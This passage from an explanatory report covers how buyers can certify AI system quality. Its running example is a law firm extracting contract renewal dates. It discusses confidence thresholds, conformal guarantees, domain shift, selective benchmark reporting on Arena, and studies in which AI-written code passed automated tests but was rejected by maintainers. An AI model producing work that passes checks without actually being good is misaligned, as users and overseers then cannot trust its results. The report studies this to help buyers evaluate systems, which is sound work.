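| 80% | 90% | 14 of 360 (3.9%) | 5.9% |
| None | 100% | 32 of 400 (8.0%) | 10.5% |

Suppose the firm will tolerate errors in at most 4% of the dates that lawyers don't check. The 80% threshold's measured error rate of 3.9% is within that limit but could be luck. The 90% threshold meets the limit even by the cautious bound. The certifier should list the thresholds in advance, test them from strictest to loosest and stop at the first that fails, which keeps the overall risk of choosing one that exceeds the limit at about 5%. With the 90% threshold, the system would supply about 4,500 of the firm's 6,000 dates, of which about 90 would be wrong, and lawyers would read the other 1,500 contracts.

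Even a perfect ranking would leave the lawyers some work. If a system is wrong on a share $\mu$ of all cases and the buyer allows a share $\alpha$ among the answers, it must decline at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of the cases, a result that *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) credits to Kotte. For 8% and 4%, that is about 4% of contracts. The 90% threshold declines 25%, because the system is also unsure about many dates that it gets right.

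A single threshold doesn't account for the cost of each error. If a lawyer's check costs €50 and a wrong date would cost €10,000, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.5%. If a wrong date would cost €500, the cut-off is 10%. A firm needs well-calibrated percentages to set cut-offs this way, but only a good ranking to use one threshold tested on known answers.

### What the formal guarantees cover

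Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The buyer first defines a loss between 0 and 1 that can't increase as the threshold gets stricter. For the firm, the loss is 1 if the system supplies a wrong date and 0 if it supplies a right one or declines. On $n$ cases with known answers, the certifier picks the lowest threshold $\lambda$ for which

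$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst result on the next case. *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to AI summaries of medical documents, states the guarantee that the expected loss on a new case stays within $\alpha$.

With a limit of 4%, the method picks the 80% threshold, because (14 + 1)/401 is 3.7%. The method is more lenient than the earlier procedure partly because it limits wrong dates as a share of all contracts, including those the system declined. A system that answered only 10% of contracts and got 30% of those wrong would have an expected loss of 3%. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold with a true loss above 4%.

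Limiting errors among the accepted answers is harder. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that accepting one more answer lowers the error rate if the answer is right and raises it if the answer is wrong, so a stricter threshold doesn't always lower it. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) gives separate procedures for the two kinds of risk. A buyer should check which one a provider's guarantee covers.

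The guarantee also requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines this as the cases having the same joint distribution in any order. Roughly, if someone shuffled the new contract in with the 400, nothing about it would tend to identify it as the new one. Random draws from the same 6,000 contracts satisfy this, but next year's contracts from new suppliers may not.

"Probably approximately correct" labelling avoids that assumption by taking its checked sample from the batch it certifies. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, designed it for datasets that combine AI and expert labels. Experts label a random sample of the batch. For any given level of uncertainty, a program uses that sample to calculate an upper bound on how many errors the batch would contain if every AI label below that level were kept. The program finds the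 highest level at which the bound is acceptable, and experts then label everything above it. If the experts are right, the share of wrong labels in the finished batch stays within the buyer's limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

The savings depend on how well the AI's uncertainty predicts its errors. With a 5% error limit, the method saved 14% to 28% of the expert labels on three text tasks, on which GPT-4o alone was wrong 19% to 38% of the time. On ImageNet photographs, it saved 60%. Trusting every label for which GPT-4o stated less than 10% uncertainty gave a 10.1% error rate on one of the text tasks, about twice the limit.

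Both guarantees are averages over many answers. If the firm used this kind of labelling with a 2% limit, up to 120 of its 6,000 dates could be wrong. All 120 could fall among the 600 amended contracts, making one in five of those dates wrong without breaking the guarantee. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) likewise notes that conformal methods do not directly assure a user that one particular prediction is reliable. The firm can ask for a separate guarantee for amended contracts, but its lawyers would have to establish more known answers in that group, and the guarantee would still be an average over the group.

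### Confidence in a new domain

A domain shift is a difference between the cases the certifier used to measure quality and the cases the buyer uses the system on. Results from 2026 studies conflict on how reliable confidence remains under such a shift.

Calibration often gets worse on unfamiliar or harder tasks. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) built a model that watches a robot attempt a task and estimates the probability that it succeeded. The model's calibration error was 0.032 on a type of robot it had seen in training, but 0.148 with unfamiliar laboratories and robots. Its ability to rank successful attempts above failed ones declined less, with AUROC falling from 0.993 to 0.890. Suvarna and colleagues asked three models to predict their success before starting a task. All three were overconfident, by 13 to 38 points on one set of tasks and by 15 to 41 on a harder set. They lowered their predictions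 for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

Confidence can also be too low. In the Princeton study, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that consistently underestimated its success on GAIA, yet all the models were overconfident on τ-bench. A buyer therefore can't correct for a new domain by subtracting a fixed number of points from the stated confidence. Thresholds can also be too strict. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), thresholds set for Qwen and Gemma models on one multiple-choice benchmark prevented the models from answering any questions on another.

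The sharpest disagreement is about whether confidence can be used to rank answers. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to find names of people, companies and places in financial filings. On new filings, the main model made errors in 34.3% of sentences, but among the 40% it was most confident about, fewer than 2% had errors. Keeping only the most confident sentences still helped on financial news, but less. On general social media posts, about 95% of sentences had errors, and no confidence signal could pick out a usefully large group of correct ones.

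The best signal also changed. The probability of the whole output ranked answers best on filings, with an AUROC of 0.839, but fell to 0.626 on social media. The probability of just the words in each name fell only from 0.801 to 0.721. The researchers attribute this to formatting, such as brackets and quotation marks, which makes up most of the output and is easy for the model to predict in any domain. On hard biomedical questions, *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found the ranking close to random.

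Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*. They tested five models on general knowledge, academic subjects and medical entrance exams. GPT-4.1's best accuracy fell from 74% on general knowledge to 45% on medicine, but its best AUROC fell only from 0.71 to 0.67. For the much smaller Ministral-3-3B, accuracy fell by almost half while the AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. These AUROCs are modest, however. They also come from picking the best of nine confidence methods for each model and subject after seeing the results, whereas a buyer entering a new domain would have to choose a method beforehand.

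Even if the ranking holds up on new data, the old threshold may let through a larger share of errors. At the 90% threshold, the contract system accepts about 80% of its right dates and 19% of its wrong ones. Suppose those two shares and the AUROC stay the same on a new set of contracts, but accuracy drops from 92% to 70%. Of 1,000 contracts, the system would then accept about 559 right dates and 56 wrong ones, so the error rate among accepted dates would be 9%, up from 2%.

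Training a model to estimate its confidence on one subject can improve its calibration on others. Finlay and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems to estimate its chance of success both before and after reasoning. After training, its calibration error on mathematics was 0.028. The error fell from 0.419 to 0.093 on science questions, and from 0.720 to 0.296 on a set of obscure facts, of which the model could answer only 5%. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that a separately trained confidence model also stayed well calibrated when moved from mathematics to factual questions.

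Even with these results, a buyer still needs known answers. According to the study of Qwen and Gemma, conformal risk control needs labelled cases from the new domain, and on one pair of open-ended trivia benchmarks even labelled cases didn't produce a usable threshold. If the firm acquires a business in Warsaw, its lawyers should establish the correct dates for a sample of the Polish contracts and test the 90% threshold on that sample before they accept any Polish date unchecked.

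## Why a provider's quality estimate may fail in a new domain

Suppose a provider advertises 92% accuracy on renewal dates, and the firm wants to use the system on the contracts of a business it has just bought in Warsaw. (The contract figures in this section are invented.) The system could do worse there for two unrelated reasons. The provider may have published the highest of several results, or it may have measured the 92% fairly but on contracts unlike the ones in Warsaw. A certifier can detect the first problem by rerunning the provider's test under fixed settings. But if the 92% was measured fairly, the rerun would confirm it, and the firm still wouldn't know how well the system reads the Warsaw contracts.

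### Why honest testers get different scores

Two careful testers can get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. One cause is the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in several steps. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs many benchmarks, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that scaffolds have a huge effect on tests of AI agents, especially with weaker models. Prompts and sampling settings vary too. But the biggest source of errors is faults in the online services testers use to access a model, and these affect new models most.

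In 2024, Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark. Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and got 55%, plus or minus 3 points. It attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't say which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompt or temperature. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting results that would at least make such a gap visible. The format flags a model if its scores on one benchmark differ by more than 5% of the scale, either between setups or between reporting organizations.

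Outside testers may not have the same system that the provider tested. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored lower in Epoch's test on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, than OpenAI had announced. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computing or a different selection of problems. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, added that every version OpenAI released used less computing than the one ARC Prize had tested.

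### Choices that raise a published score

A provider usually runs more tests than it publishes, and it can mislead buyers by choosing which results to publish, even if every published number is accurate. If two equally good systems are tested on the same ten independent benchmarks, each system has about a 95% chance of leading on at least three, and its provider can publish only those results.

A provider's score also depends on how many attempts it allows. Suppose a system gets a question right 60% of the time, and its provider counts the question as solved if any of five independent attempts succeeds. The score is then 99%, but a buyer who receives one answer has a 60% chance of getting a correct one. Tools and reasoning effort (how much work the model does before it answers) can also raise a score, and a buyer may not be paying for either. Even neutral testers sometimes report the best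 setting. For its index of model capabilities, Epoch AI takes each model's highest score across effort settings and hosting companies, which makes sense for measuring what a model can do at its best but not for predicting what a firm will get from the cheapest setting.

Providers have more room for choice when they compare their models with rivals. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes reports in which only some models work through a problem step by step before answering, or in which some are given more solved examples than others. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only 8 of the reports gave scores from rerunning the rival models under one setup. In 22, some or all of the rivals' scores came from other reports. Only 8 of the 40 included any evaluation by a third party.

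A provider can also switch models between tests. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results for its Llama 4 model "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Meta's team had used different models for different benchmarks, so no customer could have bought a single system with all of those scores.

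It is unclear how common this is. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) treats Llama 4 as a warning sign, but grants that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard or even impossible to prove. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' results on 9 benchmarks that leading labs had publicized with their results on 10 that the labs had not. It found no statistically significant evidence that labs tune their models to the publicized benchmarks or report scores selectively. Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that top labs reported with its own measurements and found no significant differences. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%.

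These checks offer only limited reassurance. Epoch's measurement for GPT-5 has a standard error of 2.2 points, so it could easily miss a score inflated by 3 or 4 points. Both checks also cover well-known benchmarks, which a lab knows outsiders will rerun, but no outsider can rerun a provider's private test on its customers' contracts.

### Private testing on Arena

The best-documented dispute about selective reporting concerns Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. On this website, people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on about 2 million of these contests and found that a few companies tested many private variants of a model but published a rating for only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

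Every rating contains some luck, so the highest of 27 is probably a lucky one. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of their own model under different names. One got 1,069 points and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different variants of a larger model, which got 1,097 and 1,059.

Arena replied that the margins of error on the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. It also objected to a simulation in the paper that showed gains of 100 points or more, because the researchers had chosen the amount of variation themselves. By Arena's own analysis, picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and this bonus disappears as new votes come in. Arena also said that any provider may test several variants if Arena has the capacity.

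Arena is right about the simulation. The paper is also inconsistent about its result, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena's point about overlapping margins is weaker, because a provider exploits noise by entering many variants. The identical copies had margins of roughly 20 points each. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average. Arena's figure of 11 points is lower mainly because scores vary less by chance with 3,000 votes.

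Fresh votes remove the luck, but they don't change what the provider selected for. A variant that wins on Arena may really be better at pleasing Arena's voters but no better at reading contracts. The Llama 4 model that Meta entered was an example. Arena said, in a statement quoted by the software blogger Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized for human preference. Willison also complained that Arena's first response to the paper skipped its most interesting point, that companies could try dozens of models and quietly withdraw the losers.

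Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every variant's score permanently, but Arena has not done so. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, providers can still test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. The winning variant's rating counts as preliminary until enough people have voted on that variant after its release. A provider that first offers a model to the public through Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

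The firm can likewise ask its provider how many versions were tested, whether the 92% score came from the version on sale, and which settings and how many attempts produced it.

### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose the provider's answers are all satisfactory. It tested one version once, with the same results as in the previous section: 96% on 320 typed contracts and 76% on 80 scans. The overall accuracy was

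$$0.8 \times 96\% + 0.2 \times 76\% = 92\%.$$

In Warsaw only 40% of the contracts are typed and 60% are scans. If the system does exactly as well on each type as before, its accuracy there will be

$$0.4 \times 96\% + 0.6 \times 76\% = 84\%.$$

The system hasn't changed and the provider hasn't exaggerated, but the error rate has doubled from 8% to 16%.

The new mix could also change which provider is best. A rival that gets 91% of typed contracts and 86% of scans right would score 90% on the provider's mix, slightly below the provider, but 88% on Warsaw's mix, four points above it.

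This reweighting needs accuracy figures for each case type, so the firm should ask for the counts behind the 92%. It also raises the margin of error, from about 2.5 points on the original 92% to about 5.7 points on the 84%, because the result for scans comes from only 80 contracts and now gets most of the weight.

### New kinds of case and new right answers

Reweighting assumes that a scan in Warsaw is as hard as a scan in the provider's test. But the provider tested contracts in English, and Warsaw's are in Polish. The system may read Polish just as well as English, or it may misread every date clause, and we can't tell which from the 96% or the 76%.

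If only a few cases are of a new type, the firm can still limit the uncertainty. Suppose the language makes no difference, but 40% of the Warsaw contracts are typed, 50% are scans, and 10% are handwritten, a type the provider never tested. The familiar types contribute 0.4 × 96% + 0.5 × 76% = 76.4 percentage points to the overall accuracy. The handwritten contracts can add between 0 and 10 points, so the overall accuracy is between about 76% and 86%, before sampling error. If every contract is of a new type, the same calculation gives a range from 0 to 100%.

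The definition of a correct answer can also change. Suppose the Warsaw office uses "renewal date" for the last day on which it can give notice, while the provider's system returns the day the new term begins. Even a system that made no errors under the provider's definition would then give the office the wrong date whenever notice is due earlier. Reweighting the old results cannot reveal these errors, because the provider marked all of those results against the old definition. The firm has to mark the answers again using its own definition.

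Real projects face all these changes at once. For example, emergency services use satellite images to map which buildings a disaster has damaged. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) points out that each disaster changes both how buildings look and how many are damaged. Damaged buildings are often rare, but in one dataset they made up almost 40% of the total. The labels also differ between datasets. One scheme sorts buildings into destroyed, damaged, possibly damaged and undamaged, while another uses destroyed, major damage, minor damage and no damage. The second scheme has no clear equivalent for "possibly damaged", and some researchers suggest counting such buildings as intact.

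### How well other benchmarks predict a new task

The firm can probably draw on results from many other tests of the provider's system. A system that does well on most of them may well do better than average in Warsaw too. Three studies from 2026 examined how well such results predict performance in a new domain.

The most encouraging study is Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which used scores from a public leaderboard that tests every model in the same way. The data covered 421 configurations, each a single model at one effort setting, and 96 of them had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Four of these benchmarks imitate paid work. Zhu hid each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation between configurations. Replacing the average with three separate factors raised this to 81%,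 but the average did better than the three factors with a different family of prediction methods.

The main reason to trust transfer is that systems differ a great deal in general capability, and whatever makes one better at science questions tends to make it better at office work too. Newer models tend to be more capable, and release date accounts for about half of the variation in this dominant factor, so a ranking of models released months apart partly reflects their age. A ranking is less informative for a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month.

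The 77% also comes from favourable conditions. When Zhu hid one work benchmark, the other three were still among the eleven. Zhu had also fitted the prediction formula to other systems' scores on the hidden benchmark, whereas the firm has no scores for any system on Polish contracts. Even so, the typical error was almost half a standard deviation, which would be about 5 points if systems' accuracies on a task had a standard deviation of 10 points.

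Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, asked whether benchmarks with the same label rank models in the same order. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then excluded eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks ranked the models similarly, and a knowledge benchmark agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as with other knowledge benchmarks. That fits Zhu's finding of one dominant capability. But when two safety benchmarks shared a label such as "bias" or "refusal", the correlation between their rankings was often weak, near zero or negative.

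Across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared way of marking answers, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared label, such as "reasoning", did.

A benchmark's label can mislead buyers about what it measures. A benchmark called BBQ tests for social bias with questions such as this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons poorly. Accuracy scores on BBQ ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did, yet BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

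Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, reached the most sceptical conclusion. They tested 23 open-weight models on four well-known commonsense benchmarks, repaired versions of those benchmarks, and eight other tasks that should require common sense. Benchmark scores predicted performance fairly well on two of the other tasks: tracking a character's false belief and judging whether a physical sequence of events makes sense. They were of little or no use for predicting performance on two others, including recognizing types of sarcasm. On average, a model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed by six places from its rank on one of the other tasks.

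Repairing the benchmarks didn't improve their predictions. Three of the four repaired versions ranked the models much as the originals had, and the fourth changed the order but predicted worse. For a buyer, correcting an answer key is necessary for an accurate score but doesn't make the score a better guide to other work.

Some of the difference between Zhu's findings and those of Gevers and Daelemans probably comes from the models and tasks they used. Zhu studied recent leading models, while Gevers and Daelemans used older families such as Llama 3 and OPT. Several of Gevers and Daelemans's tasks were also very small. With 31 questions, the standard error of a score can reach 9 points, enough to change the ranking of many of the 23 models by chance. But chance doesn't easily explain their finding that, on a task about what a speaker implies without stating it, models that did better on some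 commonsense benchmarks tended to do worse by one of the two scoring measures.

The studies also disagree about how much specific tests add. Zhu argues that the gain from three factors justifies reporting benchmarks separately, while Desai and colleagues could hardly distinguish knowledge benchmarks from reasoning benchmarks. General capability is a reasonable first guide to accuracy on the renewal dates, because extracting a date mostly requires reading well. Advice on signing is closer to the safety benchmarks, where tests with the same label can measure quite different things.

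### Why rank is easier to predict than level

It's easier to predict which of two systems will do better than how well either will do. In the simple model from the section on scores, a system's accuracy depends on its ability minus the difficulty of the task. Other benchmarks provide evidence about ability, but not about how hard the Polish contracts are. When the firm compares two systems on the same contracts, the difficulty cancels out. Suppose two systems score 92% and 88% in English, and the Polish contracts are harder by 1 on the model's scale, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the accuracy. The two will then score about 81% and 73%. The first system still does better, but neither is accurate enough for a firm that needs 90%.

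Rankings can also change in a new domain because systems have different weaknesses, as the rival that does better on scans showed. Cioppa and colleagues cite earlier computer vision work which found that it is still hard to predict how methods will rank in an unfamiliar domain. The firm should therefore try two or three promising systems in Warsaw, not just the one at the top of a leaderboard.

### Guessing accuracy before any test

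In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (November 2026), Shan, Yang and Zhao measured how useful a good guess is. They were competing to predict whether an AI system would answer each question in an unfamiliar benchmark correctly, at first without seeing any of its graded answers. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the system's name, a few public facts and some sample questions, and asked what share of the benchmark's questions the system would get right.

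To score these guesses, they worked out how many of the system's own graded answers would give an equally accurate estimate. With $k$ correct answers out of $n$, the estimate was $(k+1)/(n+2)$. On 277 pairings of a system with a benchmark, Claude's guesses had a typical error of 17 percentage points, compared with 20 for always guessing 50%. A guess was therefore about as accurate as an estimate from four graded answers, although the 90% interval for that number runs from 0 to 10. On 400 newer pairings, the typical error was 13 points, compared with 25, and a guess was about as accurate as an estimate from eight graded answers.

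Claude was better at ranking. Given two systems on the same benchmark, it picked the better one about 80% of the time, while always choosing the newer one was right 64% of the time. Nearly all of Claude's success came from recognizing the system's name. On seven benchmarks with at least 25 systems each, its guesses explained 50% to 89% of the true differences between systems after the researchers removed the average error on each benchmark. This measure therefore ignores any mistake about how hard a benchmark is for all systems.

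Most of those benchmarks and systems came out before Claude's training ended, so it may have read some of the results. On eight benchmarks released afterward, Claude guessed without seeing sample questions. It picked the better system only 2 percentage points more often than a guess based on release date alone, and even that difference could be chance. A private set of Polish contracts would also be new to every language model, so the firm should expect little from such a guess.

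For systems released after Claude's training ended, the study found that published scores on other benchmarks were the best guide to rank, identifying the better of two systems 83% of the time. But in the 277 pairings, an estimate of a system's accuracy based on its level on other benchmarks could not replace even one graded answer. Adding other systems' results on the benchmark in question supplied the missing information about the task's difficulty, and the estimate could then replace seven graded answers.

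Shan and colleagues then combine the guess with the system's graded answers. They first move the guess $q$ a quarter of the way towards 50%:

$$m = 0.5 + 0.75\,(q - 0.5).$$

They then count $m$ as if it were four answers. After $k$ correct answers out of $n$, the estimate is

$$\hat a = \frac{k + 4m}{n + 4}.$$

A guess of 90% shrinks to 80%. If the system then answers 9 of 15 questions correctly, the estimate is (9 + 4 × 0.8) / (15 + 4) = 12.2 / 19, or about 64%. The 15 answers alone would give 60%, so the guess raises the estimate by only about four points.

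In simulations, the starting guess made almost no difference after about seven answers. It also did not help overall on eight benchmarks that were not used in development, improving the predictions on five and worsening them on three. The exact weights suit a competition full of hard benchmarks, where 50% is a sensible middle. Most systems might score above 80% on renewal dates, so moving the guess towards 50% probably lowers it too much, but a modest local test will soon outweigh the guess.

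### Testing a local sample

The firm can likewise treat the provider's 92% as a starting guess that its own answers will replace. Before the test, its Warsaw lawyers define what counts as the renewal date, and the firm fixes the settings it will pay for and the accuracy it needs, here 90%. The certifier then draws 100 Warsaw contracts at random, 40 typed and 60 scanned, and two lawyers determine the renewal date in each.

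The certifier can mark 15 of them first, to catch a very poor system early. If the system were really 90% accurate, it would have only about a 0.2% chance of getting 9 or fewer right, so the certifier can stop and reject it if that happens. Stopping early only to reject a system doesn't raise the risk of passing a poor one. Suppose the system gets 12 of the 15 right. That result is inconclusive, so the certifier continues marking.

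The table compares two ways of using the provider's figure. The first applies the rule from the competition, and the second adds the provider's 400 answers to the local ones as if both came from the same contracts.

| Warsaw contracts marked | Correct | Local answers alone | 92% as a guess worth four answers | Provider's 400 answers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 81.5% | 92.0% |
| 15 | 12 | 80.0% | 80.3% | 91.6% |
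| 50 | 39 | 78.0% | 78.3% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 78 | 78.0% | 78.1% | 89.2% |

After 100 contracts, the guess hardly affects the estimate. Adding the provider's answers to the firm's still gives an estimate of 89.2%, which hides most of the drop. Giving a guess more weight than four answers is justified only if the firm has good reason to think the provider's contracts resemble its own, and the best evidence of that is the firm's results on its own contracts.

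The certifier should base the pass or fail decision on the local answers alone. The system got 78 of 100 correct, which gives a 95% interval of about 69% to 85%, so it falls short of 90% in Warsaw. The 84% from reweighting is inside that interval, so the larger share of scans could explain the whole drop from 92%.

The breakdown by type is more useful to the firm than the total. Suppose the system got 38 of the 40 typed contracts right (95%) and 40 of the 60 scans (67%). Polish seems to cause little trouble in typed contracts, so the firm might use the system for those and have lawyers read the scans. But 40 typed contracts are too few to certify 90% accuracy on them, since the interval starts at about 84%. The certifier would need more typed contracts, probably about 180 in total. The certifier can also use the same sample to recheck the confidence threshold.

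The firm should keep some marked contracts that the provider never sees. Cioppa and colleagues call such cases "golden samples" and warn that even reporting scores on them leaks information, because a developer can keep adjusting a system until its score rises. By 2024, the organizers of the ARC Prize, an AI competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 secret tasks and acknowledged the risk that entrants were fitting their systems to those tasks. If the firm lets the provider challenge individual verdicts, it should replace those contracts with new ones before the next test.

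## Checking the parts of an answer that can be checked

Two lawyers can agree on a renewal date, but nobody can mark the advice to sign a contract in the same way. Still, the memo that explains the advice contains statements a lawyer can check. If it puts the supplier's liability cap at €200,000 and the contract has €20,000, the advice is unreliable however sensible it sounds. (The contract figures in this section are invented.)

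A check like this settles only part of an answer's quality. If every good answer has to pass it, then

$$P(\text{good}) = P(\text{pass}) \times P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}).$$

The pass rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of good answers. If 90% of the memos get the contract terms right, at most 90% of them are good, but the true share could be 40%. To find the true share, someone has to judge the memos that passed. Software gives the best evidence on how far the pass rate and the true share can differ, because automated tests can show that a program works, but people still have to decide whether they want it.

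### Code that passes its tests

In March 2026 METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of AI-written code for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software problems. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, drawn from three of its 12 projects. METR recruited four maintainers of those projects, the people who decide which changes go in, to review 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers said whether they would accept each change and, if not, why.

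The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted. METR didn't tell them who had written each change, or that the human ones had already been accepted. They accepted only 68% of the human changes but rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so a rejected change wasn't necessarily bad. Whether a nearly acceptable change gets accepted seems to depend partly on who reviews it.

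To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets 50%. It counted changes that failed the automated tests as rejected. On average, the acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it after. These gaps imply that about 58% of the attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Even by the adjusted figure, about two in five of the changes that passed were not good enough, which METR rounds to "roughly half" in its summary.

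There is little doubt that the gap exists, but its size is uncertain. METR's margin of error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 changes. A Wilson interval for that figure runs from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 15 and 29 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

Some changes were rejected for their style or for ignoring a project's conventions. Others were rejected because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem, so the tests had missed the kinds of faults they were meant to catch.

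The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers worked without their projects' usual automatic checks and may have recognized some of the old human changes. The study used one way of running the models on part of one benchmark, and its newest model dates from 2025. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when it counted only models that had led the field at release.

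In an earlier, smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and found none that a project could accept as it stood. They estimated, very roughly, that those four needed 26 minutes of work each, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. This review was stricter than the 2026 one because the staff counted missing tests as a fault, whereas METR told the maintainers in 2026 to ignore them.

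A reviewer's approval doesn't replace a check either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 AI-written fixes for slow code, all of which projects had accepted. Eighteen met the study's criterion for improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Approval can also hide how much help the AI needed. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), 15.4% of the accepted changes had required a reviewer's explicit involvement.

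Newer benchmarks combine both kinds of evidence. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark in which maintainers defined what would make a change acceptable in their own project. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a change earns points on weighted criteria but scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as a "blocker". A buyer of contract advice could treat a wrong liability cap as a blocker, so that good writing can't make up for it.

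### Did the tests also reject good code?

METR's method would exaggerate the gap if the tests had rejected many valid changes. METR had maintainers review 31 rejected changes from 27 tasks, and they found a valid one in only one task (3.7%). Correcting for this made little difference to the results. But when OpenAI audited the same benchmark in February 2026, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it examined.

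Most of the apparent conflict comes from how each group chose its tasks. OpenAI audited only tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, which are more likely to be faulty. METR took its 27 tasks from a pilot and a later check, and did not choose them at random or for repeated failure. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, one faulty task in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 18%.

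OpenAI checked whether a task's tests or description were flawed, for example because the tests could reject a working program, while METR checked whether a maintainer would accept the particular change that had failed. A change can deserve to fail even when the task has a faulty test. A maintainer can also reject a working change for its style after it fails a faulty test, and that case counts toward OpenAI's finding but not METR's. The 3.7% therefore probably underestimates how often the tests reject working code.

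### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long written answer has no test suite, but a certifier can build something similar by splitting the answer into separate factual claims, looking for evidence on each one, and labeling each claim as supported, contradicted or neither. The share of supported claims is called factual precision.

The result depends heavily on what counts as evidence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 medical questions and told them to back each claim with an exact quotation from clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. Typically a quotation covered most of a claim but not all. For example, one claim recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but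 the quotation gave the dose and not the week.

Most of the missing support was in the guidelines, but the model hadn't quoted it. When the researchers had another model search the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The lower figure applies to readers who will check only the quotation, and the higher one to readers who want to know whether the guidelines support the claim. Neither figure measures whether the claim is correct, because guidelines can be out of date.

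The certifier of an ordinary citation has to check first whether the source exists and then whether it supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) applied the second check to 4,649 real citations in three models' answers to biomedical research questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim for 37.4% of the citations, partly supported it for 46.7%, and was the wrong paper for the rest. The second check is also harder to automate. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), most of the eight model judges were better at judging whether a source was relevant than whether it supported the claim.

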